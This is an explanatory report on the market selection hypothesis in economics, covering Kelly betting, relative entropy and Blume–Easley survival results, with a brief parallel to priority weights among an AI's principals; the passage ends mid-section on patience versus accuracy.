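# The market selection hypothesis: the long-run fate of traders, and of an AI's principals, with inaccurate beliefs

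## What is the market selection hypothesis?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim in economics that, over a long time, trade leaves good forecasters with nearly all the wealth and bad forecasters with too little to affect prices. When someone with a poor forecast bets against someone with a better one, money tends to pass to the better forecaster. Prices should therefore become accurate too, because they depend on the opinions of the people who still have money.

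The market selection hypothesis makes two claims, one about wealth (accurate traders end up with it) and one about prices (they end up accurate). Economists have often treated these as a single claim, but either can be true without the other. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and a market contains two equally rich traders, one who puts it at 50% and one who puts it at 70%. If the price is the average of their opinions, it is 60%, which is correct even though both traders are wrong. If one of them then ends up with all the money, the price will move to 50% or 70%. Massari points out more generally in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that once the most accurate trader holds all the wealth, opposite errors can no longer offset each other. The wealth claim can also hold while prices stay wrong for a long time. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found in *The Price Impact and Survival of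 Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can affect prices whether or not they survive.

Selection is only one of the ways a price can come to reflect knowledge. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) lists two others: the balancing of opinions just described, and the exchange of information, when traders look at prices and work out what other people know. Selection needs neither, since it works by moving wealth between traders and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), defends studying selection alone, partly because people in a busy financial market may trade much faster than they learn from one another. Prices there should come to reflect knowledge mostly through shifts of wealth. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, the learning may come first.

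### From firms to traders

The argument was first made about firms. Critics of the standard theory objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to find the output that maximises profit. Alchian (1950) went further in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, arguing that under uncertainty each action has a range of possible profits, and because these ranges overlap, "maximise profit" does not identify which action to take. Alchian proposed looking at results instead of intentions, since firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses close, whether they chose by reasoning or by accident. In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be without assuming that any traveller planned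 a route.

Two cautions in Alchian's paper also apply to traders. First, success is relative, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A market can select only from the opinions that people bring to it, and the best of them may be poor. Second, luck can look like skill for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would, on average, still be playing. A firm may likewise have lasted a century by chance, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started. The hypothesis is that accurate beliefs lead to survival, and it is a good deal riskier to infer from a trader's survival that their beliefs are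 accurate.

In 1951 Stephen Enke went further than Alchian and argued that where firms compete actively, only those at or near the best possible position will last. Economists may therefore predict as if every firm knew how to secure the largest long-run profit. Milton Friedman used the same idea in 1953 to defend the assumption of profit maximisation. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had sought out the sunlight, although leaves don't calculate. A business may likewise act from habit or by chance, but he argued that it will prosper and gain the means to expand if its actions happen to match those of an informed maximiser, and lose resources otherwise.

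Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should build their models on selection itself. Blume and Easley (2002) did so in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, using a model in which firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, the firms that did not maximise profit disappeared, as Friedman expected. But as the remaining firms grew, output and prices changed, and so did the ranking of firms by profitability. The economy could cycle without ever settling at an efficient outcome. The claim about survival has also been disputed. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected present value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and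 Selection*, take this to mean that the rules that best secure survival are not the ones that maximise expected profit.

Paul Cootner stated the version for investors in 1964. If some group of traders consistently forecast stock prices better than average, Cootner wrote, they would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so bring the price closer to the true value. Fama (1965) made a similar argument in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*. Skilled traders notice when a share is rising above its intrinsic value, expect it to fall back, and sell. If there are enough of them, bubbles burst early or never form. Fama's argument assumes that skilled traders already have money to trade with, while Cootner's explains how they would get it.

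Economists often credit Friedman with the version about investors too. Blume and Easley call this attribution incorrect in *The Market Organism*, and Friedman's 1953 passage is about businesses. But their own dictionary entry, published the year after *The Market Organism*, names Friedman among those who made the argument about asset markets.

The main objection came from work on "noise traders", people who trade on signals that carry no information. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, presents a model in which noise traders move prices and earn higher returns. The model was a reply to the argument that noise traders who move prices must buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually drop out. Later work on attitudes to risk makes clear that a higher average return does not by itself determine who survives, but the objection did show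 that economists had been relying on an argument no one had properly checked.

Blume and Easley recall in their 2008 survey that they began to think about the problem in 1981 and coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" to ask whether markets redirect resources towards rational decision-makers. They liked the analogy with natural selection but warned against pressing it, since nothing in a market corresponds to a gene. They later used the phrase more narrowly, and in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) the hypothesis is that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. This report uses the narrower sense. A rational trader can still be wrong about the world, even if they always maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

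### The terms

Most of the formal work uses one basic model, which a small example can introduce. Each day is either wet or dry, and the true chance of rain is 0.6, independent of the weather on other days. Anna believes the chance is 0.6, while Bruno believes it is 0.5.

A *state* is one of the things that can happen at a given date, here "wet" or "dry". A *belief* assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. Bruno's, for instance, gives two wet days in a row a probability of 0.25. Someone who learns, say by raising their forecast of rain after each wet day, also has a belief in this sense, because their day-by-day forecasts determine a probability for every sequence. Any rule for revising forecasts, sensible or not, corresponds to some belief.

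A *discount factor*, written β, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a person values the next period relative to this one. With β = 0.95 per day, a unit of utility tomorrow is worth 0.95 of a unit today, and a unit the day after is worth 0.95² ≈ 0.90. A trader who consumes cₜ on day t, and gets utility u(cₜ) from it, then ranks plans by

U = E[ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) ],

where the expectation E uses the trader's own belief, true or not.

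An *Arrow security* is an asset that pays one unit if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise, for example a ticket that pays one loaf of bread if tomorrow is wet. In a *complete market*, traders can bet on every state at every date. Here, the market is complete if wet tickets and dry tickets are both on sale every day. If the only asset were a savings account that paid the same in any weather, Anna and Bruno could not bet on rain, and the market would be incomplete.

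Arrow securities also give "accurate price" a clear meaning. Suppose a wet ticket costs 0.57 loaves today and a dry ticket 0.38. Buying both secures one loaf tomorrow for 0.95. Dividing each price by 0.95 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which can be compared with the chances of rain and of dry weather. Blume and Easley make this comparison only where the economy has the same total amount to consume in every state, because otherwise scarcity would also affect prices. If rain ruined the harvest, bread would be scarce on wet days and people would pay extra for wet tickets. The adjusted price of a wet ticket would then exceed the probability of rain even if everyone forecast perfectly. When the total is constant and all traders hold the true probabilities, the adjusted prices equal those probabilities.

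An allocation is *Pareto-optimal* if no one can be made better off, by their own beliefs and utility, without making someone else worse off. Suppose Anna and Bruno each have one loaf tomorrow whatever the weather. This allocation is not Pareto-optimal, because both would gain from a deal in which Bruno gives Anna 0.09 of a loaf if it rains and Anna gives Bruno 0.11 if it stays dry. Anna thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, so she expects to gain 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 of a loaf on average. Bruno thinks it is 0.5, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.09, which is also 0.01. Even if both are cautious, with logarithmic utility for example, the stakes are small enough that each still expects to be better off. At least one of them must be mistaken about the weather, but this doesn't matter here because Pareto optimality is judged by each person's own beliefs. In the basic model,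 trade in a complete market continues until no such deals remain, so the resulting allocation is Pareto-optimal.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that acts for several people, called its *principals*. Suppose the AI multiplies each principal's expected utility by a number, called that principal's *priority weight*, and adds up the results. If Anna and Bruno are the principals, they could agree that the AI will always give them equal priority. But both may expect to do better under an agreement that gives Anna more priority after wet days and Bruno more after dry ones, just as both expected to do better with the bet on bread. An efficient agreement among people who disagree about facts therefore contains bets in which the winner gains priority. Over many days, one principal could lose most of their influence over the AI, even though they agreed to every step in advance. A theorem on priority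 weights shows that the parallel with traders' wealth is exact, so results about markets bear on the design of such an AI.

A trader loses in the long run, or *vanishes*, if their share of wealth or consumption tends to zero. Otherwise they *survive*. A trader whose share halves every year vanishes, even though they never go bankrupt. One whose share keeps sinking to 1% and climbing back to 30% survives. Papers differ on the details. Blume and Easley define survival by consumption, and they call some survivors "negligible". A negligible survivor's share returns to a sizeable level infinitely many times, but so rarely that the fraction of time spent there tends to zero, so a trader can survive and still have hardly any influence on almost every day.

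### Relative entropy

To say that one trader is more accurate than another requires a measure of error. The measure that fits this subject is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If state s has true probability pₛ, and a trader gives it probability qₛ, then the relative entropy of the trader's belief is

D(p‖q) = Σₛ pₛ ln(pₛ / qₛ).

For Bruno, with a truth of 0.6 and a belief of 0.5,

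D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 ≈ 0.020.

The unit is the nat, meaning that the logarithm is natural. Relative entropy is zero for anyone whose probabilities are exactly right, such as Anna, and positive for everyone else.

The *likelihood ratio* of two beliefs is the probability that one gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Anna's belief to Bruno's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Relative entropy is the average amount by which the logarithm of this ratio grows per day, here two hundredths of a nat. That is very little, and a single dry day cancels the gain from a wet one, but the growth adds up. Over 100 days of which 60 are wet, the logarithm grows by about 2.01, so Anna's belief gave that sequence about 7.5 times the probability that Bruno's did. If only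 50 of the days had been wet, Bruno's belief would have given the sequence the higher probability, by about the same factor.

Relative entropy is not quite a distance, because exchanging truth and belief changes it: if the chance of rain were really 0.5, someone who believed 0.6 would have a relative entropy of 0.0204 nats a day, against Bruno's 0.0201. Errors of the same size can also have different relative entropies. A trader who believed 0.7 would miss the truth by the same 0.1 as Bruno but would have a relative entropy of 0.023. A trader who gave no probability to a state that can occur would have infinite relative entropy and would gladly sell every claim to consumption in that state. Such traders could not survive in Blume and Easley's model, so Blume and Easley exclude them from the start.

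## Why does betting in proportion to one's beliefs win in the long run?

Suppose a bettor divides their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. When an outcome occurs, their wealth is multiplied by a factor proportional to the probability they gave it. These factors compound over many bets, so the ratio of two such bettors' wealth changes by the likelihood ratio of their beliefs. In the long run, this favours the bettor whose beliefs have the lower relative entropy with respect to the true probabilities. Gambling theorists first showed this for bets at fixed odds, and economists later extended it to markets, where the traders' own bets set the prices.

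### Bets at fixed odds

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire before anyone else does. The teams are equally matched, so other people still bet at even odds. The gambler has to decide how much to stake on each tip.

A gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on every bet, so a single loss leaves them broke. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, works through a case where each bet wins with probability 2/3 and the gambler plays for 50 days. Expected wealth grows by a third each day and ends at about 1.77 million times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the case of 50 wins in a row, which has about one chance in 640 million.

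Now suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money each day. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series about two thirds of the bets win, so the logarithm of wealth grows per day by about

g(f) = ⅔ ln(1 + f) + ⅓ ln(1 − f).

The growth rate g is greatest at f = 1/3, where it is about 0.057. At that stake, a gambler who wins two thirds of the bets has about 17 times the starting sum after 50 days. Staking more than about 62% makes g negative, even though every bet is favourable. A gambler who staked 75% each day would have an expected wealth of about 70,000 times the starting sum after 50 days, but would be left with about 1% of the starting sum if two thirds of the bets won.

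Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it, and not because of how the gambler values money. His argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. If the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week and would not let him bet his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximise his expected winnings each week.

There is another way to describe the stake of one third. At even odds, holding back two thirds of the money has the same effect as betting all of it, with 2/3 on a win and 1/3 on a loss. Either way, a win leaves the gambler with 4/3 of their money and a loss leaves them with 2/3. The stakes now equal the probabilities. Kelly showed that this division gives the fastest growth for any number of outcomes and at any odds, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. It is now known as the *Kelly rule*. To see why the odds drop out,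 let pₛ be the probability of outcome s, aₛ the share of wealth staked on it, and oₛ the payout per unit staked. The expected growth of log wealth is

Σₛ pₛ ln(aₛoₛ) = Σₛ pₛ ln aₛ + Σₛ pₛ ln oₛ.

The gambler's choice affects only the first sum, which is largest when aₛ = pₛ. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the gambler should keep some money in reserve, and the best stakes then depend on the odds.

Kelly compared this gambler only with others who stake the same proportions every time. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to change their stakes based on everything that had happened so far. He found that a rival whose stakes do not come close to the Kelly rule eventually has a negligible fortune compared with the Kelly bettor's. He also found that no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a target fortune as the target grows very large.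 *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends these results to a wider class of bets and shows that the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most one, so at any given date a rival has at most a one in ten chance of being ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor.

For market selection, the relevant point is that someone must bet in proportion to their beliefs to end up with the money. This doesn't prove that people ought to bet this way. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. Economists still disagree about how far the rule suits real investors.

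The formula also gives the cost of a mistake. Suppose the bettor stakes according to a belief q while the true probabilities are p. Write the odds as 1/πₛ, so that πₛ is the probability the odds imply for outcome s. Log wealth then grows on average by

Σₛ pₛ ln(qₛ/πₛ) = D(p‖π) − D(p‖q).

The bettor gets richer if their belief is closer to the truth than the odds are, as measured by relative entropy, and poorer if it is further away. At fixed odds, everyone could get richer at the bookmaker's expense. When the other bettors set the odds, a bettor can only gain money that others lose.

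### When the traders set the prices

In their 1992 paper *Evolution and Market Behavior*, Blume and Easley replaced the bookmaker with a market. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) use and summarize the same model in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. Each day the traders put all their wealth into Arrow securities, one for each state. The results below would be the same if all traders first consumed the same fraction of their wealth. Each trader is small enough to ignore their own effect on the price.

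Scale the units so that total wealth is one. There is one security of each kind, which traders can buy in fractions, and it pays out the whole of that wealth if its state occurs. Trader i has wealth wᵢ and puts a share aᵢₛ of it into the security for state s. The price of that security must equal the total amount that traders spend on it:

πₛ = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢₛ.

These prices add up to one, so they can be compared directly with probabilities. A trader who wants to maximize the expected growth of log wealth faces Kelly's problem with odds of 1/πₛ, and so sets aᵢₛ equal to their own probability for s. Easley and colleagues call this betting one's beliefs. A trader with logarithmic utility who also consumes part of their wealth each day makes the same choice. If everyone bets this way, the price of a state is the average of the traders' beliefs about it, weighted by wealth.

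Trader i's money buys wᵢaᵢₛ/πₛ units of the security for state s. If s occurs, their new wealth is therefore

wᵢ′ = wᵢaᵢₛ/πₛ.

This is awkward to follow over time, because the price depends on everyone's wealth and changes every day. But all traders face the same price, so it cancels when one trader's wealth is divided by another's:

wᵢ′/wⱼ′ = (aᵢₛ/aⱼₛ) × (wᵢ/wⱼ).

If traders i and j bet in proportion to their beliefs, aᵢₛ/aⱼₛ is the likelihood ratio of their beliefs for that day, and it multiplies the ratio of their wealth. Other traders can affect how rich i and j are, but not the ratio of their wealth.

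Suppose Anna correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6, Bruno puts it at 0.5, and each starts with half the wealth. The price of a wet ticket is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Anna spends 0.30 on wet tickets and gets 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.545 of the total. Bruno spends 0.25 and gets the remaining 0.455. If it rains, Anna has 1.2 times Bruno's wealth, and the next day's price of a wet ticket is slightly higher because her opinion carries more weight.

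| | Anna's share | Bruno's share | Anna's wealth ÷ Bruno's | Price of a wet ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.550 |
| After one wet day | 54.5% | 45.5% | 1.2 | 0.555 |
| After one dry day | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0.8 | 0.544 |
| After 100 days, 60 of them wet | 88.2% | 11.8% | 7.5 | 0.588 |
| After 100 days, 50 of them wet | 11.5% | 88.5% | 0.13 | 0.511 |

Only the number of wet and dry days matters, not their order. With 60 wet days in 100, the price moves most of the way to 0.6. This takes time, as the last row shows. Bruno is ahead after 100 days if 55 or fewer were wet, which has a probability of about 18%.

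By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the ratio of Anna's wealth to Bruno's grows in the long run by an average of D(p‖q_Bruno) − D(p‖q_Anna) per day, which here is about 0.020. The same formula applies to any two traders who keep their stakes fixed, so any trader whose stakes do not have the lowest relative entropy in the market will vanish.

### Wealth shares as probabilities

Imagine a forecaster who never trades. She thinks the chance of rain is either 0.6 or 0.5 and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Her forecast of rain is 0.55. After a wet day she applies Bayes' rule, and the probability she gives to the first possibility becomes

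(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.545.

This is the same calculation that gave Anna's wealth. Anna's share of wealth replaces the probability that the chance of rain is 0.6, Bruno's share replaces the probability that it is 0.5, and the price replaces the forecast. Each will match the quantity it replaces every day from then on, whatever the weather. Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner. The description applies to prices, since neither Anna nor Bruno ever changes their mind.

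Known facts about Bayes' rule now carry over to prices. If one or more traders have the correct belief, their combined share of wealth tends to one and the price tends to the truth. If nobody is correct but one trader is closer than the rest, that trader's share tends to one and the price settles at their mistaken belief. Traders who are equally wrong behave differently, as a later section explains. Until wealth has shifted in this way, there is no reason to trust the price, because the traders' starting wealth acts as the prior and may be unrelated to how accurate their beliefs are.

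The same formula limits how badly prices can forecast in total. Anna's share of the wealth after any number of days is her starting share, multiplied by the probability she gave to the whole sequence of weather and divided by the probability implied by the prices. Her share cannot exceed one, and she started with one half, so the prices must have given the sequence at least half the probability that she did. Her total advantage over the prices, measured in log-likelihood, therefore never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however many days pass. If she had started with 1% of the wealth, the limit would have been ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so prices can take much longer to catch up with an accurate trader who starts out poor.

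### Assets that pay in more than one state

Most real assets pay something in many states. Suppose a hill farm yields three loaves on a wet day and one on a dry day, while a valley farm yields one on a wet day and three on a dry day. The hill farm produces 3/4 of all the bread on wet days and 1/4 on dry days. With a 0.6 chance of rain, its expected share is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The natural extension of betting one's beliefs is to divide one's wealth according to these expected shares, with 55% in the hill farm and 45% in the valley farm.

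In *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (2002), Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues proved that an investor who follows this rule eventually owns everything, with one exception. Their result covers incomplete markets and rivals who change strategy as events unfold. It also allows today's state to affect the chances of tomorrow's, in which case the investor uses expected payoffs given today's state. The exception arises when the rule comes to coincide with buying the *market portfolio*, an equal fraction of every asset on sale. Someone who owns 5% of every asset receives 5% of whatever the assets pay, so their share of total wealth stays the same. In Anna and Bruno's market, a trader who knew nothing about the weather could survive this way by dividing their money in proportion to the ticket prices.

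These assets lasted only one period. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, in *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, extended the work to assets that last, pay dividends and can be resold at a profit or a loss. In their model, each investor always divides wealth among the assets in the same proportions. If one group invests in proportion to expected dividends and everyone else uses different proportions, only that group survives, however little it owned at first. No other fixed division has this property.

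This line of research, called evolutionary finance, compares investment rules by their results, as Alchian compared firms, without assuming anything about what investors want. But it does assume that everyone consumes the same fraction of their wealth, and the 1992 paper showed that a lot can depend on that assumption.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A trader's returns depend on how they bet, whatever they believe. If Bruno always put 60% into wet tickets because six was his lucky number, he would do as well as Anna. By the same reasoning, someone with correct beliefs who does not bet in proportion to them will do as badly as someone who makes the same bets because their beliefs are wrong. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that, even when everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, a trader who rationally maximises expected utility with correct beliefs can be driven out of the market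 if their utility is not logarithmic, and the traders who replace them need not be rational.

To see how, suppose Carla knows that the chance of rain is 0.6 but is bolder than Anna. Economists measure attitudes to risk by *relative risk aversion*, written γ, which describes the curvature of utility. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and larger values mean more caution. Carla has γ = 1/3. Bruno, who still bets according to his belief of 0.5, owns nearly all the wealth, so the price of a wet ticket is about 0.5. For a trader who believes the chance of rain is q, Blume and Easley give the best share to bet on rain at these odds as

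a = q^(1/γ) / (q^(1/γ) + (1 − q)^(1/γ)).

For Carla this is 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.77. Her expected wealth rises by about 11% a day, and her bet is not a mistake given her taste for risk. But after 100 days, 60 of them wet, she has about 0.5% of her starting wealth. A stake of 0.77 is further from 0.6 in relative entropy than Bruno's stake of 0.5. As Carla gets poorer, the price stays near 0.5, so she keeps betting the same way and her share keeps shrinking.

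Carla would not always lose. If she and Bruno had started with equal wealth, her purchases would have pushed the price up to about 0.57. She would then have staked about 65% on rain, which is close enough to the truth for her to gain on Bruno on average. The outcome can therefore depend on the traders' starting wealth as well as the accuracy of their beliefs.

Too much caution also slows the growth of a trader's wealth. With γ = 2 and the price at 0.5, an accurate trader would stake only about 55% of their wealth on rain, and would fall behind someone with logarithmic utility who wrongly believed the chance was 0.57. This disadvantage shrinks as the rival grows rich, because the price rises towards 0.57 and the cautious trader's best stake rises with it.

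Saving matters as well. If Anna saved 95% of her wealth each day and Bruno saved 98%, the difference would add ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031 a day to the log growth of Bruno's wealth relative to Anna's, more than the 0.020 he loses through his worse forecast. Bruno would end up with all the wealth, and the price would tend to 0.5. The 1992 result therefore guarantees success only for a trader who bets the correct probabilities and saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else.

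Carla's loss is puzzling because the informal argument for market selection was based on accuracy, not attitudes to risk. She could bet on every state, knew the true probabilities and chose the best bets by her own standards, yet she lost her money to someone whose beliefs were wrong. If that happens in general, markets favour people with logarithmic utility at least as much as people with accurate beliefs, and a price can stay wrong forever even though someone in the market knew the true probabilities.

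The weak point was that the example fixed how much Carla saves and let her choose only what to buy. A trader who maximises expected utility over time would choose both. Carla expects excellent returns, so she may want to save much more than Bruno does. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that when traders choose their own saving in a complete market, and total consumption stays within fixed bounds, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

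## When do accurate traders win whatever their attitude to risk?

Accurate traders win whatever their attitude to risk if they can bet on everything and choose how much to save, if they are as patient as their rivals, and if the total amount to consume stays within fixed bounds. Two papers established this. In one of them, *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) studied a Lucas tree economy, where all income comes from a fixed stock of assets whose yields vary by chance, as the yields of fruit trees do. The traders are equally patient, meaning they have the same discount factor, and they choose how much to save. Sandroni proved that if some of them forecast accurately, those who don't will lose their wealth, so prices become accurate too.

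In their 2006 paper, Blume and Easley proved a similar result for every Pareto-optimal allocation of bounded resources. The result covers any outcome of a complete market, as well as any efficient division of the bread by a planner. They also let traders differ in patience.

### How saving rescues Carla

Carla, with γ = 1/3 and the correct belief of 0.6, lost her money to Bruno in a model where everyone saved the same fraction of their wealth. Now suppose that traders choose how much to save, and that the supply of bread is the same every day. Everyone has a discount factor of 0.8, which is unrealistically low for a day but keeps the arithmetic simple. Bruno owns nearly everything and has logarithmic utility, so he saves 80% of his wealth each day. The price of a wet or a dry ticket is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 loaves.

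If Carla is choosing well, she cannot gain by eating slightly less today and spending the difference on tickets. While she is too poor to affect prices, her consumption must therefore be (0.6/0.5)³ ≈ 1.73 times the previous day's after a wet day, and (0.4/0.5)³ ≈ 0.51 times after a dry day. To sustain this, her wealth has to change by the same factors. The tickets she needs cost 0.4 × 1.73 + 0.4 × 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of her wealth, so she saves about 90% of it.

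The table compares Carla with two other poor traders who know the true chance of rain: Anna, who has logarithmic utility, and Daniel, who is more cautious. The last three columns give the average daily growth of the logarithm of each trader's wealth relative to Bruno's.

| Trader | γ | Share of savings bet on rain | Share of wealth saved | Growth from bets | Growth from saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
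| Carla | 1/3 | 77% | 89.6% | −0.053 | +0.113 | +0.060 |
| Anna | 1 | 60% | 80% | +0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |
| Daniel | 2 | 55% | 79.6% | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.010 |

Carla divides her savings between wet and dry tickets as before, and her bets still do worse than Bruno's, but she now saves enough to more than make up for it. After 100 days, 60 of them wet, her wealth would be about 420 times what she started with, as long as she was still too poor to affect prices. When she had to save the same fraction as Bruno, she ended up with about 0.5% of her starting wealth after the same weather.

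Boldness and saving go together because, in this kind of utility function, a trader with a low γ doesn't much mind consumption that varies, whether between wet and dry days or between early and late dates. Carla expects high returns, so she is happy to eat little now and a lot later. In each row of the table, the total is Bruno's relative entropy of 0.020 divided by γ. It is positive for all three traders, so they all gain on Bruno.

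### Deriving the survival index

The table covers only traders who are poor and have one type of utility function. The general proof starts from Pareto optimality. An allocation is Pareto-optimal only if it maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities,

λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + …,

for some set of weights λᵢ that are not all zero, subject to the limit on how much there is to consume. A trader with a weight of zero would get nothing, so suppose all the weights are positive.

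Let h be a history, meaning the weather on each of the first t days, and let pᵢ(h) be the probability that trader i gave to that history at the start. Trader i's consumption in that history is cᵢ(h), and uᵢ′ is their marginal utility, the extra utility from one more crumb. Giving trader i an extra crumb in history h raises the weighted sum by λᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h)uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)) per crumb. If this number were higher for Anna than for Bruno, taking a crumb from Bruno and giving it to Anna would raise the sum. At the maximum, therefore, any two traders i and j must satisfy

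λᵢ βᵢᵗ pᵢ(h) uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)) = λⱼ βⱼᵗ pⱼ(h) uⱼ′(cⱼ(h)).

This is the *first-order condition*. When the allocation comes from a market, λᵢ is one divided by trader i's marginal utility at the start. A trader who starts out richer consumes more, which means a lower marginal utility and a higher weight.

Rearranging the condition gives

uⱼ′(cⱼ(h)) / uᵢ′(cᵢ(h)) = (λᵢ/λⱼ) × (βᵢ/βⱼ)ᵗ × (pᵢ(h)/pⱼ(h)).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the two traders' beliefs. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

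(1/t) ln[uⱼ′(cⱼ(h)) / uᵢ′(cᵢ(h))] = (1/t) ln(λᵢ/λⱼ) + ln(βᵢ/βⱼ) + (1/t) ln(pᵢ(h)/pⱼ(h)).

As t grows, the first term on the right tends to zero, so starting wealth has no effect on who wins in the long run. The second term is constant. For the third, suppose that each day's state is independent of the others and has true probabilities p, and that traders i and j always forecast qᵢ and qⱼ. If state s has occurred nₛ times, the third term is

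Σₛ (nₛ/t) ln(qᵢₛ/qⱼₛ).

By the law of large numbers, nₛ/t tends to pₛ, so this sum tends to D(p‖qⱼ) − D(p‖qᵢ). The whole right-hand side therefore tends to

[ln βᵢ − D(p‖qᵢ)] − [ln βⱼ − D(p‖qⱼ)].

Blume and Easley call the quantity in each pair of brackets that trader's *survival index*.

Suppose trader i has a higher index than trader j. Then the ratio uⱼ′/uᵢ′ grows without limit. Trader i can never consume more than the total available, so uᵢ′ cannot fall towards zero. Therefore uⱼ′ must grow without limit, which requires trader j's consumption to tend to zero. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market thus vanishes. If one trader has a higher index than everyone else, that trader ends up consuming nearly everything.

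Utility functions appear only on the left-hand side. The proof uses one fact about trader j's utility, that very high marginal utility means very low consumption, which holds for Carla, Anna and Daniel. The curvature of the utility function determines how far consumption must fall to produce a given rise in marginal utility, so it affects how quickly a trader vanishes but not whether they do.

Blume and Easley also explain the result without algebra in their dictionary entry. Anna is certain that in the long run 60% of days will be wet, and Bruno is certain that 50% will be. Each gives zero probability to practically every infinite sequence of weather that the other thinks possible. Bruno will therefore sell his claims to bread in the distant future of a world with 60% wet days, because he is sure that world will never occur. Anna will likewise sell her claims for a world with 50%. Both think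 the claims they sold are worthless, but 60% of days do turn out to be wet, so the claims Bruno sold are the ones that deliver bread.

### What the assumptions do

If traders share a discount factor, ln β is the same in every index, so the ranking depends only on relative entropy. If their discount factors differ, the proof still works, but the most accurate trader may lose.

The upper bound on total consumption keeps the winner's marginal utility from falling towards zero. In an economy that grows without limit, the winner could become so rich that their marginal utility fell towards zero. The ratio of marginal utilities could then grow forever even though the other trader's consumption stayed well above zero. Attitudes to risk can affect survival in such economies, though Blume and Easley note that the result still holds if growth is slow enough. They can also affect survival when preferences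 do not have the standard form.

The lower bound prevents total consumption from shrinking towards zero. Without it, total consumption could shrink that far, everyone's consumption would shrink with it, and we could no longer identify the losers by their falling consumption.

The proof also assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero, which economists call an *Inada condition*. This guarantees that everyone with a positive weight always gets something. Without it, suppose that Anna has utility ln c and Greta has utility ln(1 + c), so Greta's marginal utility at zero is only 1. There is one loaf a day, and both have correct beliefs and the same discount factor. If Greta's weight is lower than Anna's, the weighted sum of their utilities is greatest when Anna gets the whole loaf every day, even though Greta's survival index is as high as hers.

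Complete markets make the market outcome Pareto-optimal. If traders cannot bet on some states, the first-order condition need not hold across traders, and inaccurate traders can win.

The theorems also require a finite number of traders, or at least of kinds of trader. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, considered an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn, so they always know the true chance of red. Each unskilled trader sticks to one forecast forever, and together their forecasts cover every number between 0 and 1. All the traders have the same discount factor and γ, and γ is below 1. Massari found that the skilled traders almost certainly vanish as a group.

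The share of red draws settles at some number, and the unskilled traders whose forecasts lie near it become rich by luck. As a group, the unskilled traders have beliefs as accurate as those of the skilled traders. But they disagree with one another, so each expects high returns from betting, and with γ below 1 this leads them to save more. In Massari's example, therefore, accurate traders lose their wealth but prices still become accurate, so only the market selection hypothesis's claim about prices holds.

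### When patience beats accuracy

The survival index measures impatience and inaccuracy in the same unit, and both count against a trader, so a trader can make up for more of one with less of the other. Suppose there are three traders, and the true chance of rain is still 0.6.

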